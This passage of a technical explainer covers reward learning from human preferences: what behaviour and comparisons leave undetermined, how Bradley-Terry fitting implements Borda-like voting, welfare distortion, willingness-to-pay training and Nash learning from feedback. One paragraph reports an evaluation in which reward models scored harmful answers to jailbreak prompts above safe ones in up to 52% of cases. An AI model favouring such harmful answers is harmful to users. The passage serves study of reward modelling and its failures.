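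Economists who study choices over time have a similar result, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces to 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends that result to much more general sets of states and actions. Researchers can add a rule that selects one reward from the group, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, but behavior doesn't favor that reward over the rest.

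Skalse and colleagues also analyzed comparisons and gambles. The table lists what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined. It omits rewards for steps that can never happen, because no evidence determines them.

| Evidence | What remains open | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Noisily rational policy | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among next states | Yes |
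| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping with the same potential for every starting state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of histories | Nothing | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of histories | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order and signs of the rewards | Not always |
| Choices between gambles on whole histories | The scale, and potential shaping with the same potential for every starting state | Yes |

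The row for gambles matches the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, with the shift in utilities appearing here as a shared starting potential.

In theory, noisy comparisons of parts of histories determine the reward function exactly, because a person can compare a single step with an empty clip, which contains no steps and has a total reward of 0. If she prefers the step 73% of the time and k is 1, the step's reward must be log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Real experiments don't show people empty clips, though, and if k is unknown, the scale of the reward function is also undetermined.

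### Why mistakes can be informative

Noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward function than noiseless ones. A person who always picks the better option will pick it 100 times in 100, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so their choices don't show how large the difference in reward is. If people make fewer mistakes as that difference grows, we can measure it by counting their mistakes.

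The advantage depends on the kind of noise. Skalse and colleagues point out that it holds for Boltzmann noise, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula, but not for many other kinds. For example, if someone presses the wrong button 10% of the time, she picks the better option 90% of the time however much better it is, so even unlimited data show only the order of the options. The exact shape of the curve relating reward gaps to win rates also matters. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99.9% win rate implies a gap about seven times as large as a 73% win rate does. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, the gap is about five times as large.

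People also make mistakes because they don't notice things. In the model that Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proposes, the log-odds of choosing one response over another are

default + attention × true difference in reward

The default covers habits such as favoring the response on the left or the more familiar format. Votes between two pieces of code might split evenly because the two are equally good, or because one has a security hole that hardly anyone spots. The Bradley-Terry model infers nearly equal rewards in both cases. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the votes exactly, so more votes of the same kind can't separate rewards, attention and defaults.

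Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. For example, the best of three contract summaries might have an unusual layout that makes it hard to compare with the others, so readers prefer it to each of them only 60% of the time. The other two share a layout, which makes an omission in the worst one obvious, so readers prefer the second-best to the worst 88% of the time. These percentages come from one of Xing's examples. With equally many votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the second-best summary first because it wins 64% of its comparisons on average, while the best wins 60%.

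Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes on each pair of chatbots imply a gap in reward between them. If a single reward function explained the votes, the gap between A and C would equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The gaps departed from this rule by more than chance would explain, so no reward function could reproduce them. Uneven attention would have this effect, but disagreement between voters might too.

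### A separate constant for every prompt

In chatbot training, a history is usually a single response, and the prompt is its starting state. People compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't determine how the scores for one prompt relate to the scores for another. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that, under the Bradley-Terry model, r(x, y) + c(x) fits the comparisons as well as r(x, y) does, where c(x) can be a different number for every prompt x. Luna and Miso could score 1 and 2, or 1,001 and 1,002, while the scores for a medical question stay the same.

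For many purposes, adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x doesn't matter. It doesn't change which response is best. In the formula for RLHF's ideal policy, it multiplies the weight of every response by exp(c(x)/β), a factor that cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Wu and colleagues prove that DPO's updates don't depend on the constant either. But the updates of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF when they wrote, do. PPO estimates how much reward to expect from each prompt, and changing the constant changes the error in its initial estimate. PPO can therefore produce different results with two reward models that contain identical information about preferences.

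The constant matters when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a large set of responses as training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A random selection would average 2.83, while six open reward models selected responses that averaged 3.20 to 3.33. *Poolwise* then used separate responses to estimate each model's average score for each prompt, and subtracted it from the model's scores. This kept the order of responses within every prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

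The largest loss was for a model trained on pairwise preferences. Its constants must have contained useful information even though the comparisons didn't determine them, perhaps because of how the network generalizes between prompts, but developers can't count on that. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own models. Some learned only the differences between ratings within each prompt, while others also learned each prompt's average rating and selected responses that were about 0.1 points better. The models that learned only the differences were slightly more accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt, so a developer who tested only that ability would have chosen a model that selects worse responses.

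Another solution is to ask people to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason against this and argues that it can improve the data, because the responses tend to differ more in quality. Some of the questions would be strange, such as whether "Miso" is a better cat name than a given paragraph is an explanation of diabetes. A similar problem arises between people, because comparisons can't show whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss.

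### When the environment changes

Developers often want a reward function because they hope it will still apply in new situations where a copied policy would fail. But rewards that are interchangeable in one environment can be very different in another.

Suppose the traveler can also take a bus worth 6 points. When the train is late half the time, it is worth 5, so she takes the bus. Then the railroad improves, and only 10% of trains are late. If she likes being on time, the train is now worth 9, and an assistant should book it. An assistant that had learned the reversed reward would value the train at 1 and keep booking the bus.

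The error can be arbitrarily large. If the train earns −126.25 points for arriving on time and 136.25 for arriving late, the average is still 5 on the old railroad but −100 on the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any choice of average rewards for the actions in each state whose chances of leading to the next states have changed, some reward function gives exactly those averages in the new environment and still fits all the behavior from the old one. The proof solves two equations for each such action, one for the old average and one for the new.

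Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a robot on a slippery grid, where it often slides diagonally. Two rewards both favor moving right on this grid, but on a dry floor one favors right and the other left. Skalse and Abate also prove that even a small change in the environment can completely reverse the order of policies.

Changing the discount causes a similar problem, because potential shaping keeps two rewards equivalent only under the discount used in the shaping. If the courier's discount falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the original reward makes the station route worth 5, so the direct route, worth 8, is better. The shaped reward still makes the station route worth 9, so it still favors that route.

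The theorem about changed environments requires rewards that can depend on the next state, such as whether the train arrives on time. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be shifted between next states, and most of the freedom to vary it disappears. Potential shaping can still cause errors, since its effect depends on where actions lead. The restriction is reasonable only if the restricted reward describes what people care about. Someone who buys a train ticket cares about the arrival as well as the purchase. A designer can record the arrival as a separate state, but the learner then needs data about that state.

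These are also worst cases. Skalse and Abate note that a learner might do much better if the true reward is probably simple and the learner favors simple rewards. Observing people in several environments helps too. If the traveler used both the old railroad and the new one, her choices would rule out the reversed reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently different training environments guarantee transfer even when the data from them doesn't fully determine the reward.

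### Separating goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how people turn their values into behavior. Real people procrastinate, misjudge risks and forget things, and no simple formula captures all of this. Skalse and Abate studied how wrong the Boltzmann model can be before it leads to errors. If the learned reward only has to identify the best policy, the model can be quite inaccurate, provided the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the model can safely be wrong only about the value of k. Any other error in the model can produce a wrong ranking for some rewards.

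In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about a person's reward function without assuming anything about her rationality. They describe the person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all her skills, habits and mistakes. They assume that the observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R), but knows it perfectly, including what she would do in every possible state.

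Any reward function can fit a person's behavior, because some planner would produce that behavior from it. Suppose a woman usually wins at chess. She may want to win and choose her moves well. She may want to lose but always choose the worst move for losing. She may want nothing and move from habit, or she may want to make exactly the moves she makes, for their own sake. All four explanations predict the same games. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation can also fit what she does there.

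Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. In any reasonable programming language, reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little length, so "wants to lose and is terrible at it" is about as simple as "wants to win and is good at it." The explanations based on habit and on making moves for their own sake are close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine.

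"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" concludes that learning values from behavior requires "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish. Asking people directly doesn't avoid the problem, because answering a question is also behavior. RLHF relies on the normative assumption that people choose better responses more often than worse ones. This is far more plausible than the reverse, but their choices alone can't establish it.

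### Keeping a belief over many rewards

When data can't determine a single reward function, an assistant can remain uncertain about which one is right. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant have the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant assigns a probability to each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches her act.

A robot clearing out a house estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants an old vase gone, in which case throwing it away is worth 1 point, and a 40% chance that she treasures it, in which case throwing it away is worth −10. If the robot considered only the likelier reward, it would throw the vase away. Averaging over both rewards gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so leaving the vase, which is worth 0, is better. If asking the owner first subtracts 0.1 points, it is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5 on average,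 which is better still. If the same action were best under every plausible reward, the robot could act without asking.

Now the owner puts flowers in the vase. If she is eight times as likely to do this when she treasures the vase as when she doesn't, the robot's probability that she treasures it rises from 40% to 84%. That ratio must come from a model of how she behaves, including what she would have done if she didn't care about the vase. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the assistant's update depends on her whole policy as well as the action it sees. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats her choices as messages about her utility function, with errors that follow a bell curve. A different error distribution would lead the assistant to different beliefs.

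Until recently, assistance games were mostly toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work typically considered at most about ten possible rewards, in small grids with goals such as collecting lemons. Its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰, so having many possible rewards no longer rules the approach out. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games with many rounds, in which the person's preferences may change between rounds.

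Keeping a probability distribution over explanations makes the ambiguity safer but doesn't remove it. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two explanations predict exactly the same behavior, evidence never changes their relative probability. If an assistant starts out thinking that the chess player is 99 times as likely to want to win as to want to lose, it will still think so after a million games. This is fine if the starting belief is sensible, but then the designer has supplied the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann called for by choosing that belief.

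*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a person may not have a utility function at all, which is different from being unsure which one she has. If she can't weigh justice against mercy on a single scale, none of the utility functions the assistant considers is correct, and more evidence may only make it more confident in a wrong one. Groups can have the same problem even when every member has clear preferences. An assistant that treated the 51–49 vote between A and B as noisy evidence about one shared reward would conclude that A is very slightly better than B.

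## Rankings: what happens when many people's comparisons become one score

Adding the votes on C reverses that order. A reward model fitted to all three comparisons scores B well above A, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. When people disagree, fitting one score per response combines their votes into a single ranking, and the training formula determines the voting rule.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

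A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another response drawn at random. People prefer B to A 49% of the time and to C every time, so B's score is 0.745. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted a similar voting rule in the 18th century.

| Response | Share of votes won | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 0.51 | 0 |
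| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 0.245 | −0.80 |

The fitted rewards, with A's set to zero, are in the same order as the Borda scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the orders always match if there are unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and the reward model can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof.

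Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)), so that the Bradley-Terry model's predicted chance that y beats z is σ(r(y) − r(z)). If we nudge r(y) upward, the training loss changes at a rate proportional to

Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y preferred to z)]

where the sum runs over the other responses z. At the best rewards this must be zero, since otherwise moving r(y) would improve the fit. So each response's average predicted win rate equals its average true win rate, which is its Borda score.

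Now let every response also face itself and win half the time, both in the predictions and in the votes. This keeps the two averages equal. It also means that every response faces the same opponents, so a response with reward t has an average predicted win rate of

f(t) = average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z

This function rises with t. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and vice versa.

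The proof guarantees only that the averages are right. In our population, A beats B 51% of the time and C 51% of the time, but the fitted model predicts 33% against B, wrongly making B the winner, and 69% against C. The errors cancel, so A's average is still 51%. The model also predicts that B beats C 82% of the time, though all 100 people prefer B.

B may still be the right answer, because all 100 people rank it first or second, while 49 put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favoring compromises that no group strongly objects to. Critics reply that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones. People can reasonably disagree about this, but a developer who reads the scores as estimates of a shared opinion won't notice that there is a choice to make.

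The result also depends on which responses the researchers happened to include. If they removed C, A would win, even though nobody prefers C to B. When A and B are equally common among the responses that people compare, B leads once C makes up more than 2% of those responses.

People can gain by misreporting their preferences, another known weakness of Borda's rule that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose the 51 people who like A best claim to prefer C to B. B's score falls to 0.49, and A wins with 0.51. The other 49 can't make B win, but they can keep A from winning by also claiming to prefer C to B. C then wins with 0.745, and everyone gets a response they consider worse than B. Paid contractors may have little reason to misreport, but users who care how a chatbot discusses abortion or immigration might have one.

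### Two standards in one dataset

Votes can also conflict because people were judging different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. This includes who the person is, their mood and the instructions they received.

They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the more harmless one. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data alone scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of jailbreaks. One trained on the harmlessness data alone did so for 4%, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful of two ordinary answers. A model trained on both halves scored the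 harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response instead of one. In our population, A would get a wide range, because 51 people ranked it first and 49 ranked it last. The method can detect a mixture of criteria that nobody recorded. On the Anthropic data, hidden context accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 23% for the harmlessness half, but 47% for the two together.

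A developer can then judge responses by the bottom of their range. Using the lowest 1% of each range cut the rate of harmful choices to 20% with one version of the method and 13% with another, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from using the bottom of the range, since judging responses by the middle raised the rate to between 30% and 32%. These figures are for reward models, and Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train chatbots with these models.

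### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers train on only the majority's choice for each pair. The proof above still applies, but every P is now 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of other responses that it beats in a majority vote. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by that share. A beats both of the others, B beats one and C beats none, so A now comes first.

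A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. Copeland's rule always ranks such a response first, but it counts a 51–49 win the same as a unanimous one. If two people moved from the larger group to the smaller, A would lose both of its pairwise votes and drop from first place to last. Under Borda, its score would only fall from 0.51 to 0.49, and it would stay second.

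Majority labels also weaken the connection between scores and preferences. When A beats B in every label, there is no best-fitting gap between their scores, as with the unanimous preference for soup over salad. The size of the gap then depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large scores. This matters because RLHF weighs the gap against the KL penalty.

### Near-duplicate responses

Voting theorists call near-copies such as "Miso" and "Miso!" clones, and Borda's rule is sensitive to them.

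Suppose the split between the two groups is 60–40 instead of 51–49. A's Borda score is then 0.6 and B's is 0.7. Now suppose there are three rewordings of B, and people choose at random between versions of B. Each version wins 40% of the time against A, half the time against the other three versions, and always against C, so its score is 0.58. A still scores 0.6 and now ranks first, because the model that generated the responses happened to produce four versions of B. With the original 51–49 split, A would overtake B only once there were 49 versions of B.

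Researchers can merge exact copies before training. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that no such preprocessing makes the standard fit robust to near-copies, which are much more common. It instead proposes weighting the comparisons, where a response's weight is the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other candidate. The four versions of B are so close together that they split the weight B would have had alone. If A, B and C originally had equal weights, this weighting keeps B's lead over A the same as it was before the rewordings.

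The guarantee requires that people's preferences change only gradually between similar responses, and someone has to choose how to measure similarity. "Take this with alcohol" and "don't take this with alcohol" differ by only one word. If the measure treats them as clones, the weighting reduces the influence of both, though one of them may be dangerous.

### How a fit can reverse a unanimous preference

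So far we have assumed that the reward model can give every response its own score. Under that assumption, the scores at least preserve unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers B to C, B has a higher Borda score because it also does at least as well as C against every other response. But a real reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Changing the score of one response therefore changes the scores of others.

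Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which a reward is a weighted sum of features. They prove that the best-fitting weights can rank two responses in the opposite order from every voter. This holds for Bradley-Terry and a broad class of other training losses. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, find an incorrect value in the proof but note it is easy to correct.

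The original example uses six responses, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four are enough. Suppose a reward model scores condolence letters by two features, detail and warmth, measured relative to a short letter.

| Letter | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |
| Short, revised | −0.01 | 0.01 |

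Two thirds of readers like warmth and detail, and count warmth twice as much. The other third care only about brevity. Both groups prefer the revised short letter to the original, the first because it is warmer and the second because it is shorter. But fitting a Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes on all six pairs gives weights of about 0.33 for detail and 0.21 for warmth. The revision gains 0.0021 for warmth and loses 0.0033 for detail, so it scores lower than the original.

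The two groups disagree about every pair except the pair of short letters. Those disagreements keep the weights small, because large weights would imply very confident predictions about votes that split two to one. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget. Pairs that differ a lot or that point in a common direction influence the fit most, and a difference of 0.01 has almost no influence.

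The reversal in this example is also tiny, about a thousandth of a point, and would hardly affect a trained model. Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. Still, every standard voting rule follows a unanimous preference, so it is a weakness that training can violate one even with perfect data.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the same failure can occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitably limited parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. For polynomials of degree d, their construction uses d(d+1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. It takes more responses to cause the failure in a more flexible model, but real datasets are very large.

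As a remedy, Ge and colleagues first tried majority labels. With these, a weighted sum of features follows the majority on every pair whenever some choice of weights can do so. But they prove that any rule that ranks by a weighted sum of features and uses only majority preferences will sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. So they designed a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which fills the places in the ranking one at a time. For each place, it considers the responses that some set of weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. The rule respects unanimity, and it follows the majority wherever the features allow. They assume, however, that each voter's ranking fits a weighted sum of the same features.

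Hollender and Kraiczy prefer to keep the usual training loss and change the data. They prove that a weighted sum of features respects unanimity if the compared pairs differ in every direction equally often and always by the same amount. Developers can rescale the differences to a standard size, but covering every direction evenly is an idealization. Majority preferences can still lose with such data, though they doubt that this is a flaw. A rule that always followed the majority would switch completely from one group's view to the other's when the split passed 50%.

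Nasipuri and colleagues make no assumptions about the voters or the data. They add a small correction to each response's score and find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. Satisfying every majority preference may be impossible, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Corrections don't help score responses that weren't in the data, so a second version of the method also penalizes the feature weights for each pair they rank wrongly without corrections. On a dataset of real votes, the resulting weights violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

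### Why rankings don't determine welfare

All of these remedies aim for a ranking that respects the votes. A developer might instead want the response that does people the most good on average, which economists call maximizing utilitarian welfare. Rankings don't contain enough information to identify that response. Here are two ways our 100 people might value the responses, both consistent with their rankings.

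| | 51 people (A, B, C) | 49 people (A, B, C) | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.949 |
| Second case | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.902 | 0.541 |

In the first case, the larger group barely minds getting B, while the smaller group gets nothing from A, so B is much better. In the second case, the larger group strongly prefers A and the smaller group is happy with anything, so A is much better. The votes are the same in both cases, so the Borda scores and majorities are too. No method that uses only these votes can choose correctly both times.

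Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. If 80 of 100 students each lose 0.05 in utility from reading about it and the other 20 each gain 1, the students vote 80 to 20 against including the information, although it would help by 0.16 on average. A chatbot trained on these votes learns to leave it out.

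Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry order matches the order of average utility if people's differences from the average behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. The noise assumption might hold for tired judges, but not for low-income students who all care about the same paragraph. Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case in which the Bradley-Terry fit gets the order of average utility wrong even though the majority agrees with average utility on every pair.

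A Borda score averages how high a response ranks on each person's list, ignoring how much the person cares. This usually gives too little weight to extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be a protection as well as a defect, because a system that gave full weight to strength of preference might cater to a small group with very extreme views.

### How much welfare can be lost

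No method can always find the best response, but some do better in the worst case than others. Suppose a developer knows that one of the two cases in the table is true, but not which. Always answering A gets 54% of the best possible average in the first case, and always answering B gets 60% in the second. A model that answers A 46% of the time and B otherwise gets about 79% in either case.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure such losses for real training methods. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the achievable average utility. They assume that all utilities are between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own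 Bradley-Terry model. A number k, the same for everyone, measures how sharply people respond to differences in utility.

If every person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

When k is 5, people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the minimum loss is about 2.5. The minimum loss rises with k because people who rarely make mistakes reveal less about how much they care. If they never made mistakes, it would also grow with the number of responses.

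Without a KL limit, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score. For large k, RLHF's distortion is then at least about k, which is twice the minimum possible, and at most proportional to k². Maximal lotteries achieve the minimum by choosing a probability distribution over responses instead of scoring each one.

When Gölz and colleagues limit how far the model may move from the reference policy, they compare each method with the best policy within that limit. RLHF does much worse in this setting. Its distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. DPO has the same problem because it is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

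In response to this result, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues partly defend RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), which shares an author with the original paper. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy generates. For a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, they show that the distortion is proportional to k when the two distributions match, which is the best any method can do, up to a constant factor. When the distributions don't match, in a representative case the distortion grows in proportion to k times a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between them. Because of the logarithm, they describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

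Suppose that, for our population, the reference policy never writes C, but C is common in the comparison data. B then gets a high score for beating a response that users would never have seen. If the comparisons had used the reference policy's own responses, A would have come first. This gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons on what their model writes. Even with such comparisons, though, the best method can lose a large share of the possible welfare when each person gives only one comparison.

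### Asking people how much they care

One way to address this limit is to ask each person for a little more information. When a population splits evenly between two responses, everyone might be indifferent and choosing at random, or two groups might have strong, opposing preferences. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but a second might, because people with strong views answer related questions consistently. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole mix of preferences in a population, if those preferences have a suitably simple structure. Asking each person to choose the best of three responses can do the same, and the time people take to choose may also indicate how strong their preferences are.

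A more direct option is to ask people how large the difference is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that training needs this information even when only one person's preferences matter. They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always find the best model overall.

To prove this, suppose two models differ on two prompts. The first gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better answer to a question about style. One developer cares more about medicine and another cares more about style, so they want different models. But they agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their comparison data are identical. Any algorithm must therefore give both developers the same model, which will be wrong for one of them.

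Whitfill and Slocum show that such tradeoffs arise in practice. When they trained a model with DPO and tracked 100 test examples, the average loss improved, but 27% of the examples ended up worse than at the start. The data contained no information about which examples the training should have protected.

To measure what matters more, they borrowed a method from economics and asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five people gave more than 25,000 such answers, and said that each one took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Nobody actually paid. The reward model then learns from the squared error

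[r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w]²

where w is the amount that the person would pay to get y′ instead of y. The gap between two scores is now an estimate of a stated amount of money. Whitfill and Slocum also adapted DPO in the same way and compared the two versions.

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so people could say which model they preferred overall. Training with amounts favored the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training with amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO was right 33% of the time.

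The second experiment replaced the human judges with an existing reward model. Training on how strongly the reward model preferred one response over another produced a chatbot with a 50% higher average reward than training only on which response it preferred. This chatbot did better after 2,000 training steps than one trained with ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. The result shows how useful perfect information about preference strength would be, but people's answers are much noisier than a reward model's.

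The third experiment used the human answers to train a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and its gains were smaller.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference is substantive | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
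| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The new method was hardly better at identifying the preferred response but, as intended, it did better when the stakes were higher and worse on style. Both models were close to chance at identifying the preferred response and lost nearly all of their comparisons with GPT-4, so it is uncertain how much a stronger model would gain from the method.

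Money helps to compare one person's preferences across prompts, but comparing different people is harder, because a rich person may offer $20 to fix a typo while a poor person offers $2 to fix a wrong diagnosis. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's answers by how much those answers typically vary, which puts everyone on a similar scale. But this assumes that everyone has about as much at stake, much like scoring each of our 100 people from 0 to 1.

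## Keeping pairwise comparisons instead of a score

A reward model ranks responses, but a group's preferences may not form a ranking, even if every member's do.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, then B, then C |
| 35 | B, then C, then A |
| 25 | C, then A, then B |

A beats B by 65 votes to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle because a different pair of groups wins each vote. Whichever response a model gives, most people prefer another one.

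No set of scores can reproduce these votes, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes ranks B first, since B has the highest Borda score, even though 65 people prefer A to B.

Cycles can also arise between chatbots when a single person with a fixed ranking judges every response. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show this by adapting a classic puzzle about dice. In their example, a judge rates nine responses from 1 to 9 and always picks the higher-rated one. One chatbot chooses at random between the responses rated 2, 4 and 9, another between 1, 6 and 8, and a third between 3, 5 and 7. Each chatbot's average rating is 5, but the first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five.

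### A lottery that no response beats

A model can choose among responses at random, and the probabilities can be set so that no alternative beats it on average.

The margin of A over B is the share of people who prefer A minus the share who prefer B, or 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. B's margin over C is 0.50, and C's over A is 0.20. A maximal lottery is a distribution over responses whose average margin against every other distribution is at least zero. It is enough to check this against each single response. If the lottery gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, its average margins are:

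- against A: 0.20c − 0.30b
- against B: 0.30a − 0.50c
- against C: 0.50b − 0.20a

None of these margins can be negative. If we multiply the first by a, the second by b and the third by c, the results add up to zero. All three responses must have some chance of appearing, because any lottery that leaves one out loses to something, so all three margins must be zero. This means b is two thirds of c, and a is five thirds of c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, there is only one solution.

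| Response | People who rank it first | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% |
| B | 35% | 20% |
| C | 25% | 30% |

More people rank B first than C, but the lottery picks B less often. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's depends on the vote between A and C. One odd result is that B's probability would rise from 20% to 25% if ten of the 40 people in the largest group moved B from second place to last.

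The lottery also gives people their favorite response only 34.5% of the time, compared with 40% for a model that always answers A. Its advantage is that, on average, no majority would prefer another fixed response.

In our original population of 51 and 49 people, A beats both of the other responses, so the lottery gives A all the probability. If two people moved from the larger group to the smaller one, B would get all the probability instead. Ties aside, a maximal lottery randomizes only when there is no Condorcet winner, so it can give no weight to the preferences of a 49% minority.

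### Two policies as players

Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and colleagues, trains a model toward such a lottery. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because the network takes both responses as input, it can represent cyclic preferences.

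A preference model also depends less on which responses the researchers compared. In the original population, whether a Bradley-Terry model scores A above B depends on how common C is in the data. An ideal preference model gives A a 51% chance against B whether or not the data include C. Real preference models are trained on limited data, so they are still more accurate on the kinds of responses most common in that data.

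The next step is to treat alignment as a game between two policies, π and π′. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the payoff to π is P(π ≻ π′), the average probability that people prefer its response. The target is the policy with the best worst case:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

An opponent can hold any policy to half the wins by copying it, so the highest win rate a policy can guarantee is one half. When both players use a policy that guarantees this, neither can gain by switching to another. This is called a Nash equilibrium.

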